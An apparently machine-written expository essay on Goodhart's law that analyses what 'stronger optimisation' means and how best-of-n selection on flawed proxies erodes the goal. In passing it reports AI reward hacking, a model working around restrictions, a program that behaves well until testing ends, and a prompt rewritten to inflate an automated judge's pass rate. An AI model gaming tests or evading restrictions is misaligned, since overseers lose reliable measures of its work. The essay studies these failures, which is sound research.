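# Does a faster or more capable optimiser make proxy failures worse? Optimisation strength and speed of action in Goodhart's law

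## Proxy failure and the different meanings of a stronger optimiser

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to lose its link with a goal once somebody starts to optimise the measure. *Don't over optimize things*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates this with Bob, who is trying to make Alice's journey to a hotel as short as he can. If she takes a car to a helipad and a helicopter from there, and the driver speeds, the trip takes 57 minutes. Landing on the nearest patch of open ground should bring it under 55. Eventually Bob considers clearing a street for use as a runway, so that a private jet can take off and Alice can parachute on to the hotel roof, strapped to an instructor. The plans get worse as they get faster, because Bob was using travel time only as a proxy for a trip that Alice would be glad to take.

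That trip is the goal, meaning what the people who set a task want. Travel time is the proxy, the measurable stand-in that Bob optimises. When both can be scored on the same scale, the proxy gap is the proxy score minus the goal score. An exploit is a behaviour, such as the rooftop jump, that scores well because of a flaw in the proxy and does not serve the goal. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy score still rises while the goal score falls.

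Optimising a proxy can improve the goal before it starts to harm it. *Constructing Goodhart* describes a nail factory with a culture of needless perfectionism, which benefits, up to a point, from pressure to make more nails. It also gives a numerical example in which the goal is the sum of two quantities, x and y, under the constraint x² + y² = 2. Because y is hard to measure, x serves as the proxy. When x is 0, the sum is about 1.41. Raising x to 1 lowers y only to 1, so the sum rises to its maximum of 2. Beyond that point, any further increase in x lowers y by more than x rises. When x reaches its maximum of about 1.41, y is zero and the sum has fallen back to about 1.41.

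### Four mechanisms and the pressure each one needs

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when authorities use them for control. Later writers applied the idea well beyond monetary policy, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguished four mechanisms that had come to share the name. These mechanisms differ in how much optimisation they need.

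Regressional failure comes from noise in the proxy. If the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, picking the highest proxy scores selects partly for the goal and partly for lucky errors, so the goal comes out lower than the proxy suggests. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. Taller players are better on average, but the team will still disappoint a coach who expects ability to rise in proportion to height. Any selection on an inexact measure produces this failure, even if the optimisation is weak, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable.

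It is also mild, at least when the errors follow a bell curve. If goal and error are independent and follow the same bell curve around zero, an option with a proxy score of 2 has an expected goal score of 1, and one with a proxy score of 4 has an expected goal score of 2. The expected gap between proxy and goal doubles, but the expected goal score doubles too. This result depends heavily on the bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which overoptimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it does harm, and they prove that long-tailed errors (where huge errors are rare but not negligible) favour the law. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* draws much the same dividing line for errors independent of the goal, supporting full optimisation if the error's tail is light and restraint if it is heavy.

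Extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes beyond the range where anyone has checked the proxy. A simplified formula may fit the observed range but fail outside it, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, or the relation itself may change past some threshold. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design tolerance, so that recorded wind speed no longer predicts damage in the usual way. This mechanism requires optimisation strong enough to leave the familiar range. Demski and Garrabrant find it especially worrying because weak optimisation may give no sign of the breakdown. Good results under weak optimisation are therefore poor evidence that a proxy will hold under strong optimisation.

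Causal failure requires an intervention, but a small one is enough. Someone might notice that umbrellas and rain go together and carry an umbrella to make it rain. A teacher might alter a grade, which raises the measure of learning although the student has learned nothing more. Greater strength can still increase the damage. A few windmills hardly disturb the wind, but a great many in one area can change wind speeds enough to invalidate the model their builders relied on. Whether causal failure can happen at all, though, depends on what the optimiser can change, so it never happens in a process that only selects among finished candidates.

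Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own aims. In the standard example, which may be legend, a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras, and the country ended up with more of them. Manheim and Garrabrant add a subtler case without a bounty. A regulator's measure equals the regulator's goal plus some stray factor X. An agent who knows this favours, in advance, states in which X and the agent's own goal are both high or both low. This doesn't help the agent until the regulator picks the states with the highest scores. Those states tend to have a high X, so they also tend to suit the agent. Even weak selection by the agent is enough to turn the regulator's choice to the agent's advantage.

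Demski and Garrabrant nevertheless put adversarial failure last in a rough order of the optimisation power at which each mechanism starts to appear: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. The apparent contradiction between the two papers, both co-written by Garrabrant, arises because they consider different adversaries. The cobra breeders exist before anybody offers a bounty. Demski and Garrabrant mostly have in mind adversaries that a search finds inside a large space of candidates, such as a program that behaves well until testing is over, and a weak search will seldom reach one. Weak optimisation of a proxy may therefore be harmless on its own but harmful when adversaries like the cobra breeders are already present. The ordering is a rule of thumb and isn't based on measurements.

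Manheim and Garrabrant also claim that these failures matter more the more power someone puts into raising the proxy, which is why they regard artificial intelligence as an especially critical case. The claim is plausible, but they do not derive it or define "power". Their basic model has one adjustable parameter, a threshold c that admits only states whose proxy score is at least c. Raising c makes the selection stricter. The model has no term for how long the selection took, how many states the selector examined, or how cleverly it searched.

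### Speed, effort, skill and reach

A "stronger" optimiser can be stronger in at least four ways. Speed of action is the number of steps it takes per unit of clock time, such as the number of plans Bob considers per minute. Search effort is the total number of candidates or steps it goes through, regardless of time. Search skill is how likely each step is to find a high-scoring option, compared with blind sampling. If Bob used to work in aviation, for example, he will think of helicopters early. Reach is the set of behaviours the optimiser could produce at all, so if Bob has no money, he cannot get Alice into a helicopter however long he thinks.

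The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew part of this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent, according to the summary in Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence*. Bostrom's third form, collective superintelligence, is made of many smaller intellects working together. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, illustrates the three forms with a better baker, who may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes.

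The guide also compares a person who works at ten times normal speed with ten people working side by side. The fast person finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while the ten people find it only a bit sooner than one person would. Extra workers add search effort when a task splits into independent pieces, but they help little when each step depends on the one before.

Bostrom held that any of the three forms could, over time, develop the technology to create the others. Wilks (2019), in a Gresham College lecture, called this an odd conclusion to draw about intelligence that is merely very fast. The disagreement matters for proxies because it concerns whether speed eventually leads to skill and reach. A blind search will eventually find any option within its reach that a skilled search would have found, but this may take longer than anyone has. Extra steps do not widen reach unless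 the optimiser uses some of them to get new tools, which is roughly the route Bostrom had in mind.

### Three comparisons

Suppose that Bob normally considers one plan a minute and stops after sixty.

If Bob works twice as fast but still stops at sixty plans, he arrives at the same plan in half an hour instead of an hour, and the plan is no worse. His speed matters, however, if Alice was going to ring after forty minutes to say that she is afraid of heights. At that point the slower Bob would still have a third of his list to go, but the faster Bob would already have booked the parachute. The correction window is the time between the start of optimisation and the moment someone repairs the proxy or stops the process. Working faster leads to the same plan only if the surroundings don't change. A trader who acts twice as fast in a live market meets different prices, so the faster run no longer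 follows the same course as the slower one.

If he works twice as fast for the full hour, he gets through 120 plans, so the extra speed becomes extra search. Only plans 61 to 120 can change the outcome. If the best plan for Alice was number 30, the extra plans can only lead him further from it. If he had not found a sensible route by number 60, they may well help her. As in the nail factory, whether more pressure helps or harms depends on which side of the turning point he starts from.

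Bob's search could also improve while his pace and number of plans stay the same. A Bob who is better at finding ways to save minutes might hit on the rooftop jump at plan ten, where a less skilled Bob would have needed hundreds of plans. Skill here means skill at finding high proxy scores. A better understanding of what Alice likes would be a different improvement, and it would make the proxy failure less severe. Bob's reach can also grow with everything else fixed. If he has a larger budget, his sixty plans will include some that were previously impossible.

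Most disputes about stronger optimisers mix up these comparisons. A person who warns about fast systems is usually thinking of the full hour. A critic who replies that speed only brings the same answer sooner is thinking of the sixty plans, and both are right about the comparison they have in mind.

Bostrom's own examples, which *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes at length, shift between the two. An emulated brain running at 10,000 times human speed writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, finishing a fixed piece of work sooner. At a million times human speed, it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day, so the time is fixed and the amount of work increases.

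The technical literature can be just as imprecise. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) set out to explain why reward hacking, an AI system's use of an exploit to raise its reward or test score, gets worse "as models get smarter". One of the three causes they propose is the search pressure that training methods apply. But a longer training run adds search effort, while a smarter model has more skill, more reach or both. Evidence that one of these makes exploits more common does not show whether the others do.

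### Four meanings of "worse"

"Worse" is also ambiguous. It can mean a larger proxy gap, a lower goal score, more frequent exploits, or greater total damage, and one of these can get worse without the others. (Wang and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their proxy gap has the opposite sign.) In the bell-curve case above, the gap grows while the goal score improves. That is a problem for someone who uses the proxy score as a forecast, but someone who only wants the best available option should keep optimising.

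Total damage can grow even when the average gap, the average goal score and the frequency of exploits per run stay the same. For example, an automated process might use an exploit in one run out of a hundred, at a cost of £10 each time. If it speeds up from 100 runs a day to 10,000, its losses rise from about £10 a day to about £1,000, with no better search and no new behaviour.

A system can also use exploits less often but do more harm with each one. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in its April 2026 risk report that Claude Mythos Preview appeared to be its best-aligned model up to then. The report added that the model could still sometimes take "concerning actions" to get around obstacles, that people used it more autonomously than any earlier model, and that its skill in software engineering and cybersecurity made it more capable of working around restrictions. A drop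 in the number of exploits by such a model would be good news, but it would not show how much harm the remaining ones could do.

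## Attempts to define and measure optimisation strength

Testing whether stronger optimisation makes proxy failures worse requires a way to measure an optimiser's strength. The best-known proposal comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he scored an optimiser by how improbable its result would have been without optimisation.

### Yudkowsky's measure

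The score is the negative base-2 logarithm of the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the optimiser's preferences, as the one achieved. If Bob can choose among eight routes and picks the second fastest, two of the eight are at least as fast, counting the one he picked, so the share is a quarter and he scores 2 bits. The fastest route would have scored 3 bits and the slowest 0. Each extra bit means that the share is half as large.

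If some outcomes would be more likely than others without the optimiser, each one counts in proportion to that probability. A score of 2 bits then means a result this good had a one-in-four chance of happening anyway. A one-in-a-million result scores about 20 bits. Yudkowsky thought most optimisation scores far higher, since it would take far more than a trillion random reorderings of a book's letters to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

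The score depends on whose ranking is used. If the rooftop jump is the fastest of 1,024 equally likely plans and also the one Alice would like least, Bob earns 10 bits when the plans are ranked by travel time and 0 bits when they are ranked by her preferences. This matters for Goodhart's law because a high score on the proxy shows that the optimiser found a rare plan, but that plan may not advance the goal at all.

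### Objections to the measure

Yudkowsky conceded that nobody will be able to calculate exact scores for most real problems, and he offered the measure as an ideal against which to judge practical methods. One commenter under the essay objected that the formula ignores the number of trials and seems to depend mostly on the size of the problem. For example, suppose a program has to print the smallest whole number it can, and it prints 0. It scores about 33 bits if its printer has room for ten digits and about 66 if there is room for twenty, although it does the same thing in both cases.

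Easy surroundings can also make a weak agent look strong. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), an essay that reviews several proposals, imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing the first scores far more bits, but is no harder than pressing the second. A better baseline would help, because it would treat a taco as likelier in Berkeley than in a desert and so give less credit for finding one in Berkeley. The commenter argued that choosing the baseline then becomes the whole problem, because anyone who could say how likely each outcome was by default would already know which tasks are hard.

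In *How to measure optimisation power*, a discussion thread from 2012, a participant compared a program that does subtraction with one that finds true-or-false values for which a long logical formula gives the required result. Nobody knows an efficient general method for the second task. The two tasks can be set up so that a random guess has the same chance of success in each. Both programs then score the same number of bits, although the second would be an astonishing piece of software.

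In the same thread, a critic complained that exhaustive search, which checks every option, would get the highest possible score. The reply was that the score depends on the outcome achieved. A system that will be destroyed in a year and spends that year checking options without acting on any scores zero, because it achieves nothing. The critic then pointed out that ten minutes and ten years of exhaustive search would get different scores, so somebody has to specify the limits. They more or less settled on scoring a whole system, including its hardware and power supply, instead of an algorithm in the abstract.

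A faster optimiser can therefore score higher when there is a deadline, because it can search more in the time available. The bits measure the combined result of speed, search effort, search skill, reach and luck, and don't show how much each contributed. A later commenter under Yudkowsky's essay admitted to having confused power, which an observer can see from outside, with effort, which depends on the particular search method, for years.

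Another complaint in the 2012 thread was that bits measure how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. Suppose all solutions have values between 0 and 1, and half are worth at least 0.99. One bit is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. The number of bits is therefore a poor guide to how much good or harm an optimiser has done, even when the solutions are ranked correctly.

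### Random search and gradient descent

Yudkowsky's score most naturally describes an optimiser that draws options at random and keeps the best. Garrabrant also described such an optimiser, using "n bits of optimization" to mean sampling 2ⁿ points, but he doubted that most real optimisation resembled it. David Manheim (2019), in *What does Optimization Mean, Again?*, quoted that doubt and used it to criticise the measure.

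His main example is gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks. At each step, the method finds the small change that would improve the score fastest and makes it. It searches closely around its current position and never ranks the whole space of possibilities. Manheim compared an optimiser that searches a small area in fine detail, and so misses a much better region elsewhere, with a coarser one that finds the better region. He considered the coarser one clearly more powerful but did not know how to express this in practice in Yudkowsky's terms.

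Manheim also asked which signs of heavy optimisation are worrying. He identified extreme proxy values and extreme inputs. An unusually tall and narrow peak in the proxy may be something strange and not a real improvement. As an example of extreme inputs, a rocket designer who keeps cutting weight to save money may end up with a structural weakness that nobody has tested for. But Manheim did not think a long search by itself indicates an extreme result, since it may only mean that the problem is hard or the method inefficient.

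John Maxwell, commenting on the essay, asked how this fitted with early stopping, which means ending a training run while the score is still improving because further training often makes the system worse on new data. Demski called this a good point. The two observations are compatible, because within one run of one method, more steps usually lead further from the start, so stopping early can help. Across different methods or problems, the number of steps is a poor guide to optimisation strength, because a bad search may make little progress in a thousand steps.

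Demski thought that Yudkowsky's definition "still basically makes sense" as a measure, and that only the picture of random search behind it was wrong. Manheim broadly agreed that the definition was correct in theory. Because it depends only on the result, it applies to any optimisation process, including gradient descent, provided that somebody can supply the ranking and the baseline. Nobody can supply them for a network with billions of parameters.

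### Selection and control

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, argued that the word "optimiser" covers two kinds of process. A selection process can try any of its options, gets feedback on each, and then returns one of them. Only the final choice matters, and trying one option does not change how good the others are. A control process gets only one path through the world and cannot go back to try another. His example is a heat-seeking missile, which has to turn sensor readings into movements as it flies, with each movement affecting where it can go next.

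Yudkowsky's measure is fairly objective for selection, because the options are explicit and anyone can compare the chosen one with a random draw. For control, such as steering a guided missile, it requires a judgement about paths the missile never took. Demski also pointed out that a controller need not contain an explicit goal, so an observer may have to guess which ranking of outcomes to use.

Many systems are both selectors and controllers. A chess program is a controller in the match, where each move is final, but a selector when it searches thousands of imagined moves to choose one. Demski suggested judging such a system as a selector by how well it finds options that score highly in its model of the world, and as a controller by what happens when it acts on them. Because the model's score is a proxy, a wide gap between the two results is a proxy failure. If the model is faulty, a better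 search may only get better at finding options that the model overrates.

The distinction also explains why working faster changes a trader's course but not the plan Bob picks from a fixed list, since the trader is a controller and Bob is a selector. Demski did not claim that the boundary was sharp, and he ended the essay still "somewhat confused". He considered defining selection as optimisation in which only the end result counts, and control as optimisation in which every result along the way counts. Evolution did not fit this definition, because it looks like selection but every organism in it really lives or dies.

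### Attempts to improve on the bits

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* set out to find a standard unit of optimisation with a clear meaning, as Claude Shannon had done for information. One concern it raised was that Yudkowsky's score uses only the order of the outcomes. Coming second out of three should count for more if second place is almost as good as first than if it is barely better than last.

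The essay therefore tried a version based on utilities, which are numbers that represent how much better one outcome is than another. This version measures each outcome's value relative to the worst outcome, then calculates what fraction of the expected value comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The score depends on which outcome is worst, even if that outcome has no chance of occurring, so adding an impossible, worse outcome to the list can change it. The version also fails on the case that motivated it. With three outcomes, all of the value above the worst comes from the top two, so the fraction for the second-best outcome is always one and its score is always zero.

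Another proposal, from John Wentworth, translates any utility function into a probability distribution, so that raising expected utility is the same as shortening the description of the world under a certain code. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* found that the extra bits in this scheme are just extra units of utility. Since the choice of unit is arbitrary, multiplying every utility by ten would make the same action count as ten times as powerful.

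A sequel in August 2023 partly explained why the search had gone badly. It listed six conditions for a good measure. The measure should change smoothly, and it should not depend on the unit or the zero point of the utilities. It should be zero when expected utility stays the same, and higher whenever expected utility is higher. Its value for a gamble between two actions should be the weighted average of its values for those actions. The sequel proved that any measure meeting all six conditions is expected utility, shifted and rescaled. This is an impossibility result only when combined with a seventh, informal condition, that the measure should provide information that expected utility doesn't.

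Yudkowsky's score violates some of the six conditions. Suppose three outcomes, worth 0, 3 and 4, are equally likely. An action that guarantees the 3 scores 0.58 bits. An action that gives an even chance of 0 or 4 has a lower average value, 2, but scores 0.79 bits because the measure gives so much credit for reaching the top outcome.

Garrabrant's alternative drops the condition about gambles. It first measures how much an action disturbs the world, regardless of whether the change is good. The amount of optimisation is then the smallest disturbance that could have produced a result at least as good, so any disturbance beyond that minimum doesn't count. He measured disturbance with KL divergence, which machine learning researchers also use to track how far training or selection has moved a model.

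If the utilities in the theorem's formula are proxy scores, then a measure that meets the six conditions is only the average proxy score on a different scale. Stronger optimisers would then get higher proxy scores by definition, which would not show what happens to the goal.

### KL divergence

KL divergence compares two probability distributions over the same outputs, such as a language model's answers before and after training. It is the average of log(new probability / old probability) across all outputs, weighted by each output's new probability. Natural logarithms give a result in nats, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical, and infinite if the new one ever produces an output that was impossible under the old one.

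KL and Yudkowsky's bits agree in the special case where the ranking only separates passes from failures, and the optimiser discards every failure and keeps the passes in their original proportions. If a quarter of the original outputs pass, each remaining output becomes four times as likely. The KL divergence is then the logarithm of 4, which is 1.39 nats or 2 bits, and Yudkowsky's score is also 2 bits. The two measures differ in general because KL doesn't use a ranking. An optimiser that instead kept a quarter of the outputs, all of them failures, would have the same KL divergence.

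For best-of-n, which means drawing n candidates and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, there is a simple formula. Place all outputs on a scale from 0 to 1 by proxy rank, so that a single random draw is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of n draws lands at position u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density, which comes to

log n − (n − 1)/n.

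This is exact if ties never occur and an upper bound otherwise. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, credits the bound to Beirami and colleagues.

| Candidates drawn (n) | Upper limit on KL, in nats | The same in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 8.5 |

Because the formula grows with the logarithm of n, doubling n adds only about one bit of distance once n is large. Going from 10 candidates to 20 requires ten extra draws and going from 1,000 to 2,000 requires a thousand, yet the two doublings add similar amounts. Although distance grows slowly, a very long search can still do serious harm if the proxy's worst flaws are rare. Suppose that one output in 1,000 is an exploit with the highest possible proxy score. Best-of-10 returns it about 1% of the time, best-of-100 about 10% and best-of-1,000 about 63%.

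The upper limit can also be far above the actual divergence. If a model has only two possible answers, each with probability one half, best-of-1,000 will almost always return the one with the higher proxy score. The divergence is then about 0.69 nats, while the formula gives an upper limit of 5.91 nats.

### Why distance cannot rank danger

Suppose training moves all of a model's probability on to a single output that used to appear once in 1,000 answers. The KL divergence is the natural logarithm of 1,000, or 6.91 nats, whether that output is an exploit or the best honest answer the model could give. KL depends on how unusual the new behaviour was before training, so it doesn't show whether that behaviour is harmful.

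Gao and colleagues (2023) found in experiments that the same KL distance does not correspond to the same amount of optimisation in best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

Wahi's paper works out what can and cannot be inferred from distance. It compares three ways of changing a language model's behaviour: adjusting the model's internal numbers, selecting among its outputs, and rewriting its standing instructions. It contributes mathematics and a small worked example, but no new experiments on language models.

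Its positive result is an upper bound. If a known curve limits how large the proxy gap can be at each distance from the starting behaviour, then a method that can move no further than a given distance cannot produce a gap above the curve at that point. The bound depends on having such a curve, and Wahi offers one that requires only a limit on the proxy's errors. If the errors on individual outputs all lie within a range of width M, moving a distance d changes the average proxy gap by at most M × √(d/2).

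This bound is correct but weak. When proxy and goal both run from 0 to 1, M can be as large as 2, although the gap can never exceed 1. For a model that starts with no gap, the bound therefore stops being informative at a distance of half a nat, which best-of-4 can exceed. The bound can still be useful for small adjustments, or for proxies whose errors are known to be small, but it guarantees very little in most ordinary uses of best-of-n.

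Wahi also proves that if one method can produce every behaviour that another can, its worst possible proxy gap is at least as large. But an optimiser with greater reach may never find the worst behaviour, while a narrower search may go straight to it. Wahi adds that we cannot tell from the names of two methods whether one can produce every behaviour the other can. For example, whether training can reproduce everything a prompt can do depends on the model.

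A counterexample with three outputs shows that a greater distance from the starting distribution can go with a smaller proxy gap. All three outputs score zero on the goal, but the proxy gives 1 point to the second output only. Each output starts with probability one third, so the gap is 0.33. Moving most of the probability to the first output, a distance of 0.280 nats, lowers the gap to 0.15. Shifting a little probability from the third output to the second, a distance of only 0.013 nats, raises the gap to 0.40.

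The paper's main illustration has five outputs and two alternative proxies, all scored between 0 and 1.

| Output | Starting probability | Goal score | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A is roughly right about common outputs and badly wrong about rare ones, while Proxy B has its large error on the most common output. Before any optimisation, the average goal score is 0.31.

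Under proxy A, best-of-n first raises the goal score, to a peak of 0.68 at n = 8, because it mostly selects output c. As n grows further, it increasingly selects outputs d and e instead. By n = 100 the goal score is down to 0.29, slightly lower than with no selection, and it keeps falling towards 0.10. Under proxy B, the goal score never rises. It drops from 0.31 with no selection to 0.18 at n = 2, and is close to zero by n = 10.

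The harmful selection moves a shorter distance than the helpful one. Best-of-8 under proxy A moves 1.11 nats and more than doubles the goal score, while selection under proxy B can move at most 0.69 nats and destroys almost all of the value. A limit on distance set between those two values would block the helpful change and allow the harmful one.

Wahi ran two other methods on the same outputs. The flexible method could choose any probabilities but was penalised for distance from the starting point. Under proxy A, its goal score reached about 0.67, then fell to 0.40 as the penalty was reduced. The restricted method, meant to resemble a prompt with a limited budget, ended at 0.60 under proxy A because it could not put all its probability on output e. Under proxy B it ended at 0.04. The restriction protected the goal from a flaw far from the starting point but not from one close to it. The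 example is invented, so it cannot show how often real proxies resemble A or B, but it does show that limiting distance does not always limit harm.

Limits on prompt length are even looser, because a short edit can greatly change behaviour. Wahi cites a production system in which one revised prompt used the vocabulary an automated judge preferred. The judge's pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

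### Choosing a measure

Researchers also use cruder measures of optimisation, which suit different comparisons: the number of steps, the amount of computation, or the proxy score the optimiser reached.

| Measure | What it records | What to hold fixed when comparing | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's bits | How rare so good a result would be without the optimiser | Possible outcomes, baseline and ranking | Effort, and any mismatch between ranking and goal |
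| KL divergence | How far behaviour has moved | Starting behaviour, tasks and method | Whether the move was good or bad |
| Steps | How many candidates or updates the optimiser went through | Method, starting point and size of step | Skill, and the cost of each step |
| Compute | How many calculations it performed | Method and software | Skill, and waste |
| Proxy score achieved | How well it did on the proxy | Proxy and task | The route to the score, and the goal |

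Step count is a natural measure for studying what happens when one system searches for longer, because the system's skill and reach stay the same. It works badly for comparing a novice with an expert, who needs fewer steps to find the same exploit. Comparing their goal scores at equal proxy scores is more revealing. If two systems both score 0.9 on the proxy and the more capable one scores lower on the goal, it has used its extra ability to find worse ways of earning the same proxy score. KL divergence works best for tracking a single method from a single starting point.

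None of the five measures includes elapsed time. If a laboratory runs the same job on hardware ten times as fast, the bits, divergence, steps, compute and proxy score all stay the same. An experiment that reports only these quantities can therefore provide evidence about search effort or skill, but not about speed of action. Studying speed also requires recording how long the optimiser ran and what else changed in the meantime.

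## Mathematical models of selection on a flawed proxy

Best-of-n is the easiest optimiser to analyse, because the number of draws measures search effort exactly and nothing else about the optimiser changes. Suppose the options' goal scores follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy score is the goal score plus an independent error drawn from the same distribution.

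Proxy scores then have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a standard bell curve averages 1.54, so the highest of ten proxy scores averages 1.54 × 1.41, or 2.18. Goal and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that on average, which makes the expected goal score 1.09. The expected goal score rises to 1.77 with 100 draws and 2.29 with 1,000.

The proxy gap also grows, from 1.09 to 2.29, but the goal score keeps rising. The only argument against a longer search in this model is the extra effort, since the last 900 draws raise the goal score by just 0.52.

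### A rare exploit

Now add the rare exploit from the earlier best-of-n example, one option in 1,000 with the highest possible proxy score, and give it a goal score of −10. The numbers are invented for illustration. If each draw has probability p of being the exploit, the chance that n draws include it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

One hit is enough, because the exploit outscores everything else.

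| Options drawn | Chance of a hit | Expected goal without the exploit | Expected goal with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.77 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 2.29 | −5.5 |

With the exploit in the pool, the expected goal score peaks at about 1.11, between 25 and 30 draws, and falls back to zero by about 175 draws. The damage also depends on how bad the exploit is. If it were worth 0 instead of −10, 1,000 draws would give an expected goal score of 0.84, which is worse than ten draws would give but better than picking at random.

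In the formula, n is search effort, while p depends on skill and reach. A searcher that is better at finding high proxy scores has a higher p. If p rises to 1 in 100, a search of 100 draws finds the exploit 63% of the time, and the expected goal score is −5.7, almost the same as for the original searcher after 1,000 draws. While the chance of finding the exploit is small, it is roughly n × p, so doubling n does about as much harm as doubling p.

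If the exploit is beyond the optimiser's reach, p is zero and more searching will not find it. If a new tool raises p from zero to even one in a million, a search of ten million draws will almost certainly find the exploit. Speed of action does not appear in the formula, so it matters here only if it allows more draws.

### Where the flaw sits in the ranking

Both examples are special cases of a general formula. When all options are ranked by proxy score, the curve Q gives the average goal score at each rank. The expected goal score under best-of-n is the average of Q over all ranks, with each rank weighted by the probability that the winning option comes from it. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) use this formula to separate whether a longer search on a proxy can ever lower the goal score from how long the search must be before it does.

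Selection depends only on how the proxy ranks the options, so a proxy that overstates every option by the same amount does no harm, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* also points out. The goal score can fall with more draws only if Q decreases somewhere, meaning that options with higher proxy scores are worse, on average, than options with slightly lower ones. Checking for such a decrease is more useful than checking the proxy's accuracy, because a proxy can be badly wrong about the size of every score without ever causing a decline.

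The number of draws at which the decline appears depends on where Q starts to fall. With 64 draws, the winner comes from the top 1% of options nearly half the time. Gui and colleagues prove that if two proxies differ only in their top fraction δ, the resulting goal scores differ by at most the full range of the goal multiplied by 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ, which is the hit formula with δ in place of p. A flaw in the top 1 in 10,000 options has almost no effect on a search of 100 draws but may largely determine the result of a search of 10,000. Even a very successful trial with 100 draws therefore cannot show that the proxy is safe to use with 10,000.

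The rise and fall in the exploit example is one of four patterns that Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) list in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. The goal score may instead rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. They also state a theorem that, for best-of-n and similar methods, any bounded, non-negative goal score must follow one of these four patterns.

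That seems too strong. Suppose that the bottom half of the proxy ranking is worth 0, the next 40% is worth 1, and the top 10% is worth 0, except for the top 0.1%, which is worth 1. The expected goal score rises to 0.61 at three draws, falls to about 0.05 at 45, and climbs back to 0.63 at 1,000. Gui and colleagues prove a weaker statement, that the goal score has no more turning points than Q, and this allows for the second rise. Further search can therefore raise the goal score again after it has fallen, but nobody should count on that without knowing what the top of the ranking contains.

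### Light and heavy tails

Much of the theory deals with a narrower case, in which the error is independent of the goal and selection becomes extremely strict. The outcome then depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly extreme errors become less likely as they get larger. A bell curve has a light tail. Of the values at least four standard deviations above its average, fewer than 1% are more than five above. A power law has a heavy tail. If the chance of exceeding t is proportional to 1/t³, the chance of exceeding 2t is one eighth as large, no matter how large t is.

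*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains why the tails of the error and goal distributions matter. An option with an extremely high proxy score must have a high goal score, a large error, or both. If both distributions have light tails, very large values are so rare that most top-scoring options combine a fairly high goal score with a fairly large error. If errors are heavy-tailed and goal scores have lighter tails, an extreme proxy score most likely comes from an enormous error added to an ordinary goal score. Stricter selection then leads to larger errors and, past some point, lower goal scores.

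The theorem behind this assumes that the error is "subexponential", a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed, and that the goal's tail is lighter than the error's by more than a linear factor. Under these conditions, the expected goal score returns to its original average as the proxy threshold rises. If the error's tail is instead lighter than exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal score grows without limit, whatever the shape of the goal's tail.

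Gui and colleagues find that when a goal has a fixed maximum, the result of selection depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. If the errors follow a bell curve, the goal score approaches its maximum. If they have exponential tails, which lie between light and heavy, the score levels off between the average and the maximum. If they follow a power law, the score returns to the average.

"Catastrophic" here means only that the expected goal score returns to the average, so all the optimisation was wasted. Selection on a proxy with independent error never gives a worse expected goal score than a random draw, a result that *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* leaves as an exercise. The score of −5.5 in the exploit example was possible only because the error there was not independent, with the largest error belonging to the worst option.

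### How strict selection can safely be

El-Mhamdi and Hoang turned the tail results into rough limits on selectivity. For heavy-tailed errors, they suggest that it can be counter-productive to keep a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal across all options. Under this rule, a correlation of 0.9 only justifies discarding about the bottom half of the options. A correlation of 0.99 justifies keeping the top 14%, which is roughly best-of-7. Keeping the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

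Those alarming figures do not carry over to other kinds of error. If goal and error both follow bell curves, the limit in their analysis is about exp(−1/(2ε²)), where ε² is 1/ρ² − 1. At a correlation of 0.99, the proxy therefore remains informative down to the top one in 50 billion options. When the goal itself has a power-law tail, the harmful effect starts later than the first rule suggests. In one example, the rule gives a limit of one in 256, but the effect appeared only at around one in four million. The correlation alone therefore doesn't determine how strongly one can safely select on the proxy.

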